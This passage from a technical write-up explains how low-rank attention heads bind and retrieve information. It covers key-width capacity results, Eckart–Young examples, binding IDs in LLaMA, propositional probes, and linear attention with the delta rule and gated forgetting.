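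Adler shows that this much width is also enough by constructing weights for items with random vectors. A head first takes the dot product of its input with every item's vector. This gives a roughly one-hot vector, with a 1 for the item itself and errors of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ for the others. The head then replaces the items with random sign codes, as before.

These errors are the reason to use many heads. Suppose that one head handles $B$ items. The query picks up small amounts of about $B$ wrong codes, and so does the key. Their dot product contains about $B^2$ unwanted terms of size $\sqrt{d_h}/d$ with random signs, which add up to noise of about

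$$\frac{B}{d}\sqrt{d_h}$$

apart from a factor of $\sqrt{\log m}$ that covers the worst pair. The right match scores about $d_h$, so the head width must grow as $(B/d)^2 \log m$.

A single head that handles all $m$ items needs a key width of order $(m/d)^2 \log m$. If $m/d$ heads handle $d$ items each, each head needs a width of only order $\log m$, for a total of order $(m/d) \log m$. For 128,000 items at width 4,096, $m/d$ is about 31, so one head would need about 31 times as much key width as 31 narrow heads combined. Adler notes that this comparison applies only to heads built this way and doesn't rule out a better single-head design.

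Adding the heads' scores would merge the heads into one wide head and lose this advantage. Adler's main model instead takes the highest score from any head, which is easier to analyze than softmax.

Adler trained such layers on 64 to 512 items in model widths of 16 to 64, and looked for the smallest total key width that recognized the pairs almost perfectly (an F1 score of at least 0.99). The results fit the line

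$$D_K = 1.19 \cdot \frac{m \log m}{d}$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.944. Without three points at width 16, where the model is too narrow for the theory to apply, the slope was 0.966 and the $R^2$ was 0.992. The best number of heads grew roughly in proportion to $m/d$, and the best heads were narrow, with a median width of 11. Single heads often failed at every size tested, even though each item had only one partner and the layer never needed to attend to two places at once.

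Extrapolating the line to 128,000 items at width 4,096 gives a total key width of a few hundred, less than the 4,096 available across the 32 heads of the running example. This estimate assumes random item vectors, and the largest experiment with them had only 4,096 items.

With softmax, Adler's construction needs an extra factor of $\log m$. The correct match scores about $d_h/2$ higher than the other items, and the usual division by $\sqrt{d_h}$ reduces this gap to $\sqrt{d_h}/2$. The gap must exceed $\log m$ for the correct match to outweigh all the other items combined, so the head width must grow as $(\log m)^2$. Adler does not know whether the extra factor is necessary. In experiments, the softmax version did need more width, and several heads still performed better than one whenever there were many more items than dimensions.

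A more realistic test used a one-layer transformer with GPT-2's token embeddings, which Adler kept fixed during training. The test used 6,144 tokens, eight times the embedding width of 768. Each token had a fixed, randomly chosen partner. A prompt contained 16 pairs of tokens, each pair added together at one position, followed by a query token. The model had to find the pair containing the query's partner and return the other token in that pair.

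With two or more heads, accuracy rose steadily with total key width and approached its maximum at 512. Four or eight heads usually did best, but eight heads of width 8 were too narrow. With one head of width 256 or more, some runs collapsed to almost zero accuracy and the others stopped at about 81%. The collapsed runs failed to train, so the experiment does not measure capacity alone. Even so, the multi-head advantage does not seem to depend on random item vectors.

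### Why the results differ

The two groups of results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the inputs. In the nearest-neighbor task, the vectors are equally likely to point in any direction and are not known in advance, so any 128 directions are as useful as any others. In Adler's task, the items are fixed, so training can store each item's partner in the weights. Amsel and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs depend on all directions being equally likely, and they leave open how to extend the proofs to discrete text. They also cite an earlier proof that rank $\log N$ is enough for any *sparse* attention pattern over $N$ tokens, meaning one in which each token attends to only a few others.

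The required precision also differs. Bhojanapalli and colleagues require exact attention weights, whereas Adler requires only that right matches score clearly higher than wrong ones. The nearest-neighbor task is hard because its margins are small. At width 4,096, the dot products of $y$ with two random candidates typically differ by about 0.02. Randomly projecting the vectors onto 128 dimensions changes each dot product by about 0.09, enough to hide that difference.

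If $y$ were instead a noisy copy of one candidate, with a cosine similarity of 0.9, the same projection would almost always give that candidate the higher score. A low-rank head can therefore compare arbitrary vectors, even new ones, as long as the right match is much closer than the wrong ones. This does not work for in-context regression, because the answer depends on the exact value of $w \cdot x$, and every direction of $x$ contributes to it.

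Language models fall between these cases. Their vocabulary is finite, but after a few layers the residual stream at each position also depends on the surrounding text, so the number of possible vectors is practically unlimited. Whether a narrow head is enough then depends on how many directions distinguish the right match from the wrong ones and how close the wrong ones are to it. Kuang and colleagues report that language modeling does not seem to suffer from the low-rank bottleneck, although their language models were small, with widths of at most 1,024.

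## What a low-rank head keeps and what it discards

A head of width 128 cannot compare two 4,096-wide vectors exactly. Whether this causes errors depends on which directions the head ignores and how the vectors vary. In the most closely studied matching tasks, trained heads use far fewer directions than their width allows. When models retrieve the wrong item, other causes usually fit the evidence at least as well as limited rank does.

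### Directions that a head ignores

The key matrix $W_K$ has 128 rows and 4,096 columns, so it sends at least 4,096 − 128 = 3,968 independent directions to zero. Let $n$ be one of them. Then $W_K n = 0$, and a token with vector $y + n$ has the same key as a token with vector $y$:

$$(W_Q x)\cdot W_K(y+n) = (W_Q x)\cdot W_K y$$

The two tokens get the same score for every $x$, so no query can distinguish them. Softmax cannot restore the difference because its only input is the scores. Llama's position encoding can give the tokens different scores, but only because their positions in the text differ. The query matrix also discards at least 3,968 directions, so two vectors that differ only in those directions produce the same query.

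If two vectors differ in a random direction, on average 1/32 of the squared length of their difference lies in the directions that the key matrix keeps. The part that affects the scores is then about 18% as long as the whole difference.

A small example shows what this can do to a match. Take the toy vectors for Ann (1, 0, 2), loves (0, 3, 1) and Bob (2, 1, 0), and suppose that each word should match itself. The ordinary dot product does this correctly. It corresponds to the 3-by-3 identity matrix, which has rank 3. One rank-2 approximation drops the third entry of every vector. Another drops the direction (1, 1, 1), which amounts to subtracting a third of the product of the two vectors' sums from each score. The scores for Ann, loves and Bob, in that order, are:

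| Query | Full dot product | Third entry dropped | Direction (1, 1, 1) dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5, 2, 2 | 1, 0, 2 | 2, −2, −1 |
| loves | 2, 10, 3 | 0, 9, 3 | −2, 4.67, −1 |
| Bob | 2, 3, 5 | 2, 3, 5 | −1, −1, 2 |

Without the third entry, Ann's query matches Bob. If the head drops the direction (1, 1, 1) instead, every word still matches itself, and Bob's margin grows from 2 to 3. Neither approximation can distinguish all possible vectors, though. Without the third entry, for example, a key of (1, 0, −3) gets the same score as Ann's key from every query, while the full dot product with Ann's query is −5 for that key and 5 for Ann's.

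### Why the best approximation can pick the wrong match

The Eckart–Young theorem says which rank-$k$ matrix is closest to a given one. Write the singular value decomposition of $M$ as

$$M = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

and let $M_k$ be the sum of the first $k$ pieces. Then for every matrix $N$ of rank at most $k$,

$$\lVert M - N \rVert_F \;\ge\; \lVert M - M_k \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sigma_{k+1}^2 + \sigma_{k+2}^2 + \dots}$$

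where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the identity matrix above, every singular value is 1, so both rank-2 approximations have an error of exactly 1, and no rank-2 matrix does better. The theorem counts them as equally good, although one reverses a match and the other doesn't.

The squared error in the theorem is the average squared error of the scores when the inputs are random and vary equally in all directions. Real inputs vary more in some directions than in others, and a match depends on the difference between two scores.

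Suppose $M$ multiplies the three entries by 1, 1 and 0.1. Dropping the third removes only 0.5% of the sum of the squared singular values. For the query (1, 0, 1), the keys (1, 0, 1) and (1.05, 0, 0) have full scores of 1.1 and 1.05. The approximation lowers the first score to 1 and leaves the second at 1.05, which reverses their ranking.

Dropping a large part of $M$ can also leave the attention weights unchanged. If $M$ is diagonal with entries 1, 1 and 10, dropping the third removes 98% of the sum of squares. But if all the keys have the same third entry, that entry only adds a constant to every score for a given query, which doesn't change the softmax. The rank-2 Eckart–Young approximation would keep this useless direction and drop one of the other two.

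A version of the theorem for the largest possible error does give a guarantee. When $M_k$ replaces $M$, the difference between the scores of two keys $y_1$ and $y_2$ changes by at most

$$\sigma_{k+1}\,\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y_1-y_2\rVert$$

A match is safe if its margin is larger than this bound. In the table, the bound for Ann's query and the keys for Ann and Bob is about 5.5, but the margin is only 3, so the guarantee does not apply.

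Training adjusts a head's 128 directions to predict text, not to approximate an existing full-rank matrix, so the head can keep a direction with a small weight if matches depend on it. The theorem is therefore more useful for judging the effects of compressing a trained head than for predicting what a head will learn.

### What one head misses and what the model has lost

A difference that one head discards remains in the residual stream. The head only adds its output to the stream, so the other 31 heads in the layer and all later layers can still read the difference. In the running example, the 32 key matrices of a layer can together cover all 4,096 directions. The same head can also copy information that its keys discard, because its value matrix can read other directions.

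Researchers can distinguish the two cases by training one linear classifier on the residual stream and another on the head's keys. If only the first classifier works, the head discards the information, but the residual stream still contains it. If both fail, the residual stream at that position either lacks the information, which another position may still hold, or encodes it in a form that a linear classifier cannot read.

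Several narrow heads can also work together on a task that no single one of them performs. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer to find the value of a variable at the end of a 17-line program. To find z, for example, it might have to follow z = q, q = b and b = 8 among irrelevant assignments, and the chains had up to four steps. The model was 512 wide, with 12 layers of eight heads, each 64 wide, so every head compared positions through at most an eighth of the stream's directions. It still gave the correct value for more than 99.9% of unseen programs.

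Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the chain and used activation patching on the outputs of individual heads. Heads in layers 6 to 9 carried the number along the chain, and three heads in layer 11 moved it to the position where the model gives its answer.

Earlier in training, the same model had not yet learned to follow the chains. For thousands of steps it tended to pick the number on the first or second line of the program, so its accuracy was about 56%. Its heads were as narrow then as they were at the end of training, so their rank cannot explain these errors.

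### Measuring the directions a head uses for a feature

A head's width only sets an upper limit on the number of directions it uses. To measure how many it uses for one feature, Lee and colleagues developed the *contrastive covariance* method, which they applied to the toy heads and the lettered boxes described earlier. It works as follows:

1. Choose a feature, such as an item's place in a list, and collect many queries $q$.
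2. For each query, take a key $k^+$ that matches it on this feature and a key $k^-$ that does not, while keeping everything else the same on average.
3. Average the outer products of queries and keys in each group, and subtract:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^\top\big]$$

4. Take the singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$. The feature's rank is the number of singular values needed to reach 99% of the sum of their squares. The matching singular vectors give the feature's directions in query space and in key space.

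Consider a head of width 2 whose queries and keys each consist of two signs, such as (1, −1), and take the first sign as the feature. If the key's second sign is random, the average outer product has a single nonzero entry, in the upper left corner. It is 1 when the first signs match and −1 when they don't. Subtracting gives

$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which has rank 1 and picks out the first direction. Anything that affects both groups equally cancels.

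In the toy experiment, a head had to find the vector with the same two codes as the query. The inputs were 32 wide and the heads 8 or 16 wide. Lee and colleagues varied each code's length from 2 to 6 entries for the narrower heads and from 4 to 12 for the wider ones. The method recovered the lengths of both codes when their combined length was below the head width. Replacing one vector's coordinates in the recovered directions for both codes with another vector's moved all the attention to the other vector.

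When the codes together had more entries than the head had dimensions, the head superposed them. Lee and colleagues calculated how strongly each entry of the query's codes interacted with each entry of the key's. When the head had enough dimensions, each entry interacted almost only with its counterpart. When it had too few, entries of one code also interacted with entries of the other (a form of cross-talk), and the method no longer recovered the right ranks.

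This superposition did little harm when the entries were all 1 or −1, and accuracy stayed at 99%. A head that compresses 12 such entries into 8 dimensions loses at least four directions. But two different codes always differ by a vector with entries of 0, 2 or −2, and few or none of these vectors lie entirely in the lost directions. Lee and colleagues suggest that softmax also helps, because it turns a modest lead in score into nearly all the attention.

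Accuracy fell to about 85% for heads of width 8 when the entries were random real numbers. Limited rank could be the cause, since up to 12 dimensions again had to fit into 8, and now two codes could differ in any direction. But even at full rank, a code can have a higher dot product with a vector of larger norm than with itself. For instance, (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with itself and 2 with (2, 1). This problem is worst for codes with few entries, whose norms vary most in relative terms, so the average accuracy does not show how much of the loss comes from rank.

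#### Features in Llama and Qwen

Lee and colleagues then studied *filter heads* in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. They used 2,000 prompts and the three heads that focused most on the right items. Each of five categories, such as fruits or vehicles, had rank 1. A head that only needs to find the fruits can ignore the difference between apples and pears and give both the same score. Swapping the five category directions between two items, such as a fruit and an animal, moved much more attention from one to the other than swapping five random directions did. Some of the attention did not move, so these heads must also use features that the method did not capture.

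For the lettered boxes, the features were an item's order in the list and its identity. To isolate order, Lee and colleagues always asked about the same item and varied its position in the list. To isolate identity, they compared each prompt with a copy that replaced the item asked about in both the list and the question, for example swapping jam for a pen. Order took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten, together about a tenth of a head's 128 dimensions. The ranks stopped growing once the prompts contained enough pairs. Lee and colleagues repeated the swaps on Qwen 3 4B Instruct but give these ranks only for Llama.

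Nine codes cannot be linearly independent in two or three dimensions, so the codes for different places in the list must overlap. If they were evenly spaced on a circle, as in the previous section, the margin would be less than a quarter of the top score, which could make neighboring pairs easy to confuse. But the head has more than 100 other dimensions, so its width does not force it to encode order this way.

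The features also give a way to split up a score. Lee and colleagues divide the query into a part in the order directions, a part in the identity directions and a remainder:

$$q \cdot k = q_{\text{order}} \cdot k + q_{\text{identity}} \cdot k + q_{\text{rest}} \cdot k$$

In the example head, identity contributed more to the score than order did, and the remainder also contributed. The split revealed small mistakes that softmax would hide. One wrong box received some score for order and another for identity. The split is not unique when the order and identity directions overlap, because the overlap counts towards whichever part is extracted first.

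The remainder comes from directions that the head uses for features nobody has yet identified, because the method can find only features that a researcher thinks to test. It does not measure what the head discards, since by definition a direction that the head ignores never appears in its queries or keys.

### Binding IDs

Heads could match the right pairs through a few directions if the model marked both members of each pair with the same tag. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence of such tags, which they call *binding IDs*. Most of their experiments used the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. A typical prompt says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asks which city one of them lives in.

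They propose that the vector at a name is approximately the sum of a vector for the name and a tag vector for its pair, and that the same is true of the vector at a country:

$$\text{name}_k = f(\text{name}) + b_k, \qquad \text{country}_k = g(\text{country}) + c_k$$

The two tags for pair $k$, $b_k$ and $c_k$, can be different vectors, but the model treats them as belonging together. Addition is enough here because different pairs are at different positions, as with the toy heads.

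To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over 500 prompts. Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should swap their tags, so that the model connects Alice with Thailand. They scored the answers against the original text, so a successful swap gives an accuracy near zero:

| Change to the vectors | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
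|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries' tags swapped | 0% | 3% |
| Names' tags swapped | 0% | 1% |
| Both swapped | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors added to both | 97% | 100% |

Swapping both sets of tags restored the original pairs, as the hypothesis predicts. Changing the position encodings of the names or countries had little effect, so the tag seems to be part of the vector's content rather than a record of where the token is. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) adds that a subspace of the activations mainly encodes the order in which the pairs appear, and that editing this subspace changes which entity the model connects with which attribute. A binding ID may therefore be largely a code for "first pair" or "second pair".

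The tags also work across tasks. With three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt removed the differences between the tags, which reduced accuracy to chance, about a third. Restoring the task's own differences raised it to 88%. Differences from a task that lists all the names before the countries gave 87%, those from a task about colored shapes gave 71%, and those from short biographies gave only 47%. Random vectors left accuracy at 31%.

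The failure of random vectors is consistent with heads ignoring most directions, but a full-rank head could fail in the same way. To succeed, it would have to give a high score to a particular pair of random vectors, one added to the name and the other to the country, and it was not trained to match them.

In a better test, Feng and Steinhardt held one pair's tag fixed and moved the other's around a plane defined by the three tags. When the two tags were close, the model's accuracy was near 50%, so it could not distinguish the pairs. When they were far apart, accuracy was consistently high, even for tags that the model would not normally produce. If heads ignored the direction between two tags, moving the tags further apart along it would not help. The errors therefore look like the result of small margins, which can affect a head of any rank.

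Larger models in the LLaMA and Pythia families used binding IDs more reliably than smaller ones. Feng and Steinhardt also describe a question-answering task that the model solves with a different mechanism.

### A binding subspace with 50 dimensions

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, estimated how many dimensions the tags need in Tulu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 with a width of 5,120. They calculated a matrix $H$ of second derivatives, which measures how the strength of binding between a name and an attribute responds to small changes in both vectors. If binding strength were exactly bilinear in the two vectors, $H$ would be its matrix of weights, much like a query-key matrix for the whole model. They then took the singular value decomposition of $H$ and kept the directions with the largest singular values.

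They tested these directions on texts about three people by swapping the components of two names' vectors along them. If the directions hold only the tags, the two people should swap countries. Swapping along the 50 strongest directions, 1% of the total, was enough to produce this result. Random subspaces of every size failed because swapping within them could not exchange the tags without also exchanging the names.

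A single head of width 128 could read all 50 dimensions, so the rank limit would not prevent it from comparing tags. Fifty is only a rough estimate of how many dimensions binding needs. Three tags differ in at most two independent directions, but a subspace spanned by the average differences between the tags worked less well than the 50 directions for swapping the second and third people.

Feng and colleagues also used the 50 directions to build *propositional probes*, which turn a model's internal vectors into statements such as "Greg lives in Peru". Simple linear classifiers first identify the names, countries, occupations and foods in a text. The probe then assigns each attribute to the name whose vector has the highest similarity to it, with each direction weighted by the square of its singular value. Each text described two people and contained six facts. The table gives the share of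 texts for which the probe recovered all six and nothing else:

| Texts | Propositional probe | Same probe with 50 random directions | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple templates | 97% | 0% | 100% |
| Short stories | 55% | 0% | 93% |
| The stories in Spanish | 26% | 0% | 40% |

The lower scores on stories could come at least partly from classifier errors rather than binding. On the Spanish texts, the classifiers found the correct names 92% of the time, foods 58%, countries 88% and occupations 74%. If their errors were independent, they would get all four right for about 35% of the texts, so perfect binding would raise the probe's score from 26% to about 35%. For the English stories, the same calculation gives 68%, compared with the actual score of 55%.

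With three people, the probe's similarity scores did not clearly separate the second person from the third, although exchanging the two in the same 50 directions had worked. The model therefore still had information that the scores did not show. Feng and colleagues suggest that the 50 directions may include some unrelated to binding or leave out part of the true subspace. The weighting might also contribute. If the second and third tags differ mainly in directions with smaller singular values, squaring those values would nearly remove the difference. A small matrix error would then have a large effect on matches, as in the Eckart–Young examples, but in the probe rather than in the model's heads.

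### Retrieval among twenty pairs

Experiments with two or three pairs say little about longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups of related words in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. They distinguish three ways in which a model could retrieve an answer, and they designed pairs of prompts for which the three give different results. For example:

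- The original prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves.
- The other prompt says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves.

They copied the vector at the last token of the second prompt into the model's run on the first, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. If the vector encodes "the second pair", the model should output "jam" (the positional mechanism). If it encodes "the pair with Ann", the model should output "ale" (the lexical mechanism). If it already points to the word "pie", the model should output "pie" (the reflexive mechanism).

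With 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many other answers matched none of the three predictions but usually came from groups close to the one the positional mechanism pointed to. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms produced sharp peaks at single groups.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned this into a simple formula for Gemma 2 2B. It scores each group by adding a bell curve around the positional group, wider in the middle of the list, to separate bonuses for the lexical and reflexive groups. The formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's, where 1 means identical. A formula that used only the exact positional group reached 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from guessing all the groups equally often. Replacing only the bell curve in the full formula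 with a single peak lowered the similarity to 0.85.

These figures describe the model after an intervention that makes the mechanisms disagree. Normally the mechanisms agree, and the model is much more accurate. In one set of tests, it answered 98% of questions correctly before any intervention.

Limited rank seems unlikely to explain the confusion between neighboring groups, because the heads probably have enough dimensions to keep 20 places apart. In the theoretical examples, ten dimensions separated 1,000 items by a useful margin, and the model's own lexical mechanism picks out single groups from the same lists. The two or three dimensions that Lee and colleagues found for order in Llama 3.1 8B would fit the errors better. Neighboring places would then have similar codes because of what the heads learned rather than their width.

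The confusion also begins before the heads that retrieve the answer read the vectors. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recover a group's place in the list from the full hidden vectors. The classifiers easily identified the first and last groups, but the middle ones overlapped, and the overlap grew with the number of groups. If a linear classifier reading the whole vector cannot separate two places, a wider key matrix would not separate them either. An earlier head with limited rank could still have contributed by writing an imprecise code for order into the residual stream, but the experiments do not test this.

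Longer lists also make the text longer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences to shorter lists to match the length of the 20-group list. The results still depended mainly on the number of groups. But with about 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical mechanism also weakened. Limited rank alone cannot explain this decline, because the model's heads and the number of groups had not changed. Limited rank might make the decline worse, because every extra token adds a wrong key that the right one has to outscore. Testing that would require models that differ only in head width.

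## Storing outer products inside a head

An ordinary attention head stores each token's key and value separately. In *linear attention*, a variant that uses less compute, the head instead takes the tensor product of each value and key and adds these products into one matrix. This matrix is a full tensor product representation, with keys as roles and values as fillers. It is small enough to store because keys and values are only as wide as the head, and it takes up no space in the residual stream because the head stores it outside it.

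### From softmax to a running sum

As noted earlier, a head without softmax gives the same result as unbinding a sum of outer products. At position $i$, that result is

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} v_j\,(k_j \cdot q_i) = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} v_j k_j^\top\Big)\, q_i = T_i\, q_i$$

The sum in brackets does not contain the query, so the head can compute it before the query arrives and update it at each token:

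$$T_i = T_{i-1} + v_i k_i^\top$$

Once the head has added the outer product of a key and a value to $T_i$, it can discard both vectors. Softmax attention prevents this because it takes the exponential of each score $k_j \cdot q_i$, which cannot be written as a finite sum of terms that each multiply a function of the key by a function of the query.

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, give this derivation and show that the result matches a design Schmidhuber proposed in the early 1990s, in which one network writes the weights of another. They also identify keys and values with Smolensky's roles and fillers. However, Smolensky's construction starts from a known symbolic structure, while a linear-attention head learns all the vectors it binds.

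The head avoids the size problem of full tensor-product binding because its vectors are 128 wide instead of 4,096, which reduces their product from 16.8 million entries to 16,384, and because it doesn't write that product into the residual stream. After the last word of a sentence, $T_i$ can contain both the subject and the object, and different queries can retrieve each of them, whereas an ordinary head needs to store them at separate positions.

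### Capacity and cross-talk

If the keys are orthogonal and have length 1, the query $k_j$ returns $v_j$ exactly. Keys that are only linearly independent also allow exact unbinding, but the query must then be an unbinding vector that depends on all the stored keys. A head computes its query from a single position with a fixed matrix, so it can supply such vectors only for keys that it learned in training. In either case, a space of width 128 has room for at most 128 keys.

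A small example shows what happens beyond the limit. Let the keys be (1, 0) for a ball and (0, 1) for a book, and let the values be the toy vectors for Ann, (1, 0, 2), and Bob, (2, 1, 0). If Ann has the ball and Bob has the book, then

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1&2\\0&1\\2&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and each query picks out one column. Now suppose Ann also has a hat. No third key can be orthogonal to the first two, so let the hat's key be (0.6, 0.8). Asking about the book now returns Bob plus 0.8 times Ann, or (2.8, 1, 1.6). This vector has dot product 6.6 with Bob and 6.0 with Ann, so the nearest match is still right, but its margin has fallen from 3 to 0.6.

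With random keys of length 1, the cross-talk from $n$ pairs is typically about $\sqrt{n/128}$ times as long as the value, so at 128 pairs the two are about the same length. A head that must reproduce arbitrary values fails well below 128 pairs, while one that only has to identify the right value from a list can still work above that number.

### Overwriting a key

Texts also change which value goes with a key. Suppose Bob takes the ball from Ann in the version without the hat. Plain addition adds Bob's vector to Ann's without removing Ann's, so the ball's column becomes (3, 1, 2). This column has a dot product of 7 with both Ann and Bob, and no later step can determine from it who has the ball now.

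The *delta rule* first reads the value currently stored under the key and then writes only the difference:

$$T_i = T_{i-1} + \beta_i\,(v_i - T_{i-1} k_i)\, k_i^\top$$

The head computes the write strength $\beta_i$, between 0 and 1, from the current token. In the example, the stored value is Ann and the difference is (1, 1, −2). With $\beta_i = 1$, the update gives

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 2&2\\1&1\\0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

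so both queries return Bob, as they should. With $\beta_i = 0.5$, the ball's column would be (1.5, 0.5, 1), halfway between the two. Writing the same pair twice changes nothing, while plain addition would double it.

Each update is a gradient descent step on the squared error $\tfrac12\lVert T k_i - v_i\rVert^2$. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) points out that the additive version corresponds to the correlation matrix memories that Kohonen described in 1972.

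The delta rule does not create more orthogonal directions, so an update under the hat's key would still change the ball's column by 0.6 times the difference and the book's by 0.8 times. But it makes much better use of a limited matrix. Schlag and colleagues gave small models sequences of 40 pairs with 20 different keys, so later pairs often replaced earlier ones, and asked for the latest value for a key. The models learned the task with the delta rule but not with plain addition.

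Addition also failed on ordinary text when Schlag and colleagues carried the matrix forward through whole Wikipedia articles. Perplexity (lower is better) was above 260 with addition and 29.4 with the delta rule. The delta-rule model's state had 0.13 million numbers. Transformer-XL, which stores keys and values for a limited stretch of earlier text, scored 65.5 with a state of the same size, 30.1 with 1.05 million numbers and 27.4 with 2.1 million.

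The delta rule removes an old value only when a similar key comes along, so irrelevant material can stay in the matrix indefinitely. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, added a forgetting factor $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks the whole matrix before each write:

$$T_i = \alpha_i T_{i-1}\,(I - \beta_i k_i k_i^\top) + \beta_i v_i k_i^\top$$

They compared the resulting model, Gated DeltaNet, with models that have only one of the two mechanisms. Each had 1.3 billion parameters and had to find one fact hidden in a long text:

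| Model | How it writes | Repeated filler text, 8,000 tokens | Essays, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | Addition with forgetting | 30.4% | 56.2% |
| DeltaNet | Delta rule | 98.8% | 18.6% |
| Gated DeltaNet | Delta rule with forgetting | 91.8% | 92.2% |

When the filler text is repetitive, a model has little to store besides the fact it must retrieve, so forgetting only does harm. Essays contain much more that a model might store, and without forgetting, this material accumulates and makes the fact harder to retrieve. Gated DeltaNet handled both cases, but its accuracy on essays dropped to 29.6% at 8,000 tokens.

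*Kimi Delta Attention*, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gives each entry of the key its own forgetting factor. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) writes the update as

$$T_i = T_{i-1}D_i + \beta_i\,(v_i - T_{i-1}D_i k_i)\,k_i^\top$$

where $D_i$ is a diagonal matrix of these factors. If they are all equal, this is the same as Gated DeltaNet. With separate factors, the head can forget what it stored along some directions of key space while preserving the rest.

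### What a growing store buys

At head width 128, the matrix has 16,384 entries however long the text is. An ordinary head stores a 128-wide key and a 128-wide value for each token, or 256 numbers, so the two are equal at 64 tokens:

| Tokens | Linear attention, one head | Ordinary attention, one head |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| 1,000 | 16,384 | 256,000 |
| 128,000 | 16,384 | 32.8 million |

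Sharing keys and values among query heads raises the context length at which the key-value cache becomes as large as the outer-product matrices. In Llama 3.1 8B, four query heads share each key-value head, so a layer caches 2,048 numbers per token. One 128 × 128 matrix for each of the layer's 32 query heads makes 524,288 entries, which equals the size of the cache at 256 tokens. If eight query heads shared each key-value head, the two would be equal at 512 tokens.

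Ordinary attention uses the extra memory to keep every key-value pair separate, so softmax can act on each score before the values are mixed. With 1,000 random keys of length 1 and width 128, a linear head that queries one key returns the right value plus cross-talk about 2.8 times as long. It cannot sharpen its scores afterwards because it has already added up the values. An ordinary head that multiplies its scores by 15 puts about 99.9% of the weight on the right value, because the other keys' scores are mostly within 0.2 of zero before scaling.

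This precision also requires more arithmetic as stored keys accumulate, because an ordinary head compares each new query with every one of them. A linear head multiplies the query by a single matrix of fixed size.

### Recall at stated state sizes

Schlag and colleagues tested this limit. Their models saw between 20 and 600 key-value pairs, each with a different key of width 64, and had to reproduce the value for any key. Linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs, close to the theoretical limit of 64. When they widened the keys to 128, 256 and 384 entries by multiplying pairs of entries together, errors began near those numbers of key-value pairs. Softmax attention, using the original 64-wide keys, did better, though it had trouble converging fully beyond 500 pairs.

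That test required nearly exact recovery. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, instead had models pick the right value from a vocabulary, with 4,096 possible keys and as many values. Linear-attention models recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state, from about 8 pairs with 256 numbers to about 128 with 4,096. At a fixed state size, changing the number of parameters or the arrangement of heads made comparatively little difference.

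The 1,024-number state consisted of four heads with 16-by-16 matrices. Each matrix had room for only 16 orthogonal keys, but the model recalled about 32 pairs, or one pair per 32 numbers. At that ratio, one 128-by-128 matrix could hold about 512 pairs, four times its limit for exact recovery. With a vocabulary four times as large, each pair needed only 36 numbers, which is roughly what the earlier formula for random codes predicts.

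Softmax attention solved all the settings in the main comparison, including one with 64 pairs in 384 tokens. But a softmax layer of the same width stores 128 numbers per token, or 49,152 for the whole sequence, 48 times the size of the linear model's state. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) found a similar pattern with fewer pairs. Softmax attention averaged at least 99.9% accuracy throughout, plain linear attention did poorly with 16 or 24 pairs, and a version with forgetting improved steadily as its state grew.

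One way to enlarge the state is to bind each value to two keys. Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026), in *Triadic Linear Attention*, store the three-way product

$$T_i = T_{i-1} + k_i \otimes k'_i \otimes v_i$$

and read it with two queries. A second key of width 8 makes the state eight times as large and raises the limit for exact recovery at head width 128 from 128 pairs to 1,024. This is the same construction that Smolensky used for nested roles, but here the second key doesn't have to stand for anything in the text. On a synthetic recall test, each doubling of the second key's width roughly doubled the number of pairs a model could store. In language models with 400 million parameters, a second key of width 8 raised the average score on six recall tasks from 26.2% to 33.1%. A standard transformer scored 41.6%, with a store that grows with the text.

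#### Capacity that language models leave unused

Poor recall has causes other than state size. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a single layer on 4,096 pairs spread over about 16,000 tokens. Its state was the same size as that of one layer in their language models. The layer recalled 3,442 pairs with the delta rule and 3,018 with plain addition, while their ratio had predicted about 3,600.

The language models, with about 340 million parameters, did much worse at retrieving what they had read. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave them a passage of 2,048 tokens followed by the same passage again, and measured how often they correctly predicted the next token of the copy. Softmax attention reached 95.4% and DeltaNet 56%. With a passage twice as long, DeltaNet was right about 50% of the time, hardly better than on a passage it had not seen before. But after further training on copying, the same model reached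 99.8%.

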